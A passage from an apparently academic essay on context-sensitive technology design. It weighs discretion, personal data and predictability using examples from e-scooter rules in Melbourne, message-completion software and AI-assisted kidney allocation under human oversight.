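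The column on who gets a say is the most worrying. Every team consulted people, or could have, but those with the most to lose were usually absent. Elderly pedestrians are harder to recruit through social media than students, and kidney patients may be too ill to spend an hour on hypothetical cases. These obstacles have little to do with the theory behind a method, so a team could overcome them with more time and money, without a new method.

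### Discretion, data and predictability

Critics can reasonably object that using more context gives companies more discretion, requires more data about people and makes systems less predictable. Each objection has some support in the studies.

Discretion is easiest to see in the virtue-based patterns. Chats Over Feeds allows that a feed may be more appropriate for some applications, and a company that earns its money from an endless feed can easily decide that its own application is one of them. Removing the exception would be too strict, because many people use feeds to learn about things their friends don't know. It would be better to make conversations the default and require any company that departs from it to publish its reasons, so that outsiders can at least see whether every company is claiming the exception.

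Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that software that completes people's messages could take into account the time of day, the user's mental state and the relationship between sender and recipient. With this information, the software might well make more tactful suggestions. But it would need data showing that a user was depressed, or that she wrote differently to one colleague than to the others, and that colleague would have no say in this. The scooter records are less intimate, but the start and end of a regular trip can reveal where someone lives and works.

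However, designers can often take in context without building a machine that collects it. Kegalle and colleagues needed trip records to find out where scooters gathered, but a team could use those records to mark out parking spaces and then delete the data. The spaces would work for every rider without collecting anything about them. Much of the context that matters for a scooter, or for a car's speed on a particular street, is the same for everyone who passes, so a team can study it during the design process and give the machine a simple rule.

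That also helps with predictability. One rider's scooter shut down abruptly because she had entered a no-riding zone without knowing it. The rule was very simple, but she couldn't predict the shutdown because nothing had warned her. A more complicated system with a clear display might have surprised her less. Local rules can still cause confusion, though. Riders told Kegalle and colleagues that drivers honked at them for going too slowly, apparently unaware that the scooters couldn't exceed 20 km/h. The company's employee said that tourists from other states didn't know the rules in Melbourne, so a rule that suits a city may still work badly for people who have just arrived.

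This reply doesn't work where the relevant facts differ from person to person. Studying a hospital's patients in general won't reveal that one of them has stopped drinking, or that another is raising her sister's children. Someone has to find out such facts and decide what they mean. Most of Keswani's participants thought AI could help allocate kidneys, but 17 of the 20 advised caution and wanted considerable human oversight, and several thought a person should make the final decision.

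Oversight has drawbacks too, because people tire, have favourites and may leave no record of their reasons. They may also stop exercising judgement once a machine has given an answer. One participant welcomed this: "I can then do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret". A hospital that wanted its staff to notice what the computer had missed would have to give them time to talk to patients and track how often they disagreed with the computer, since staff who never disagreed might have stopped checking.
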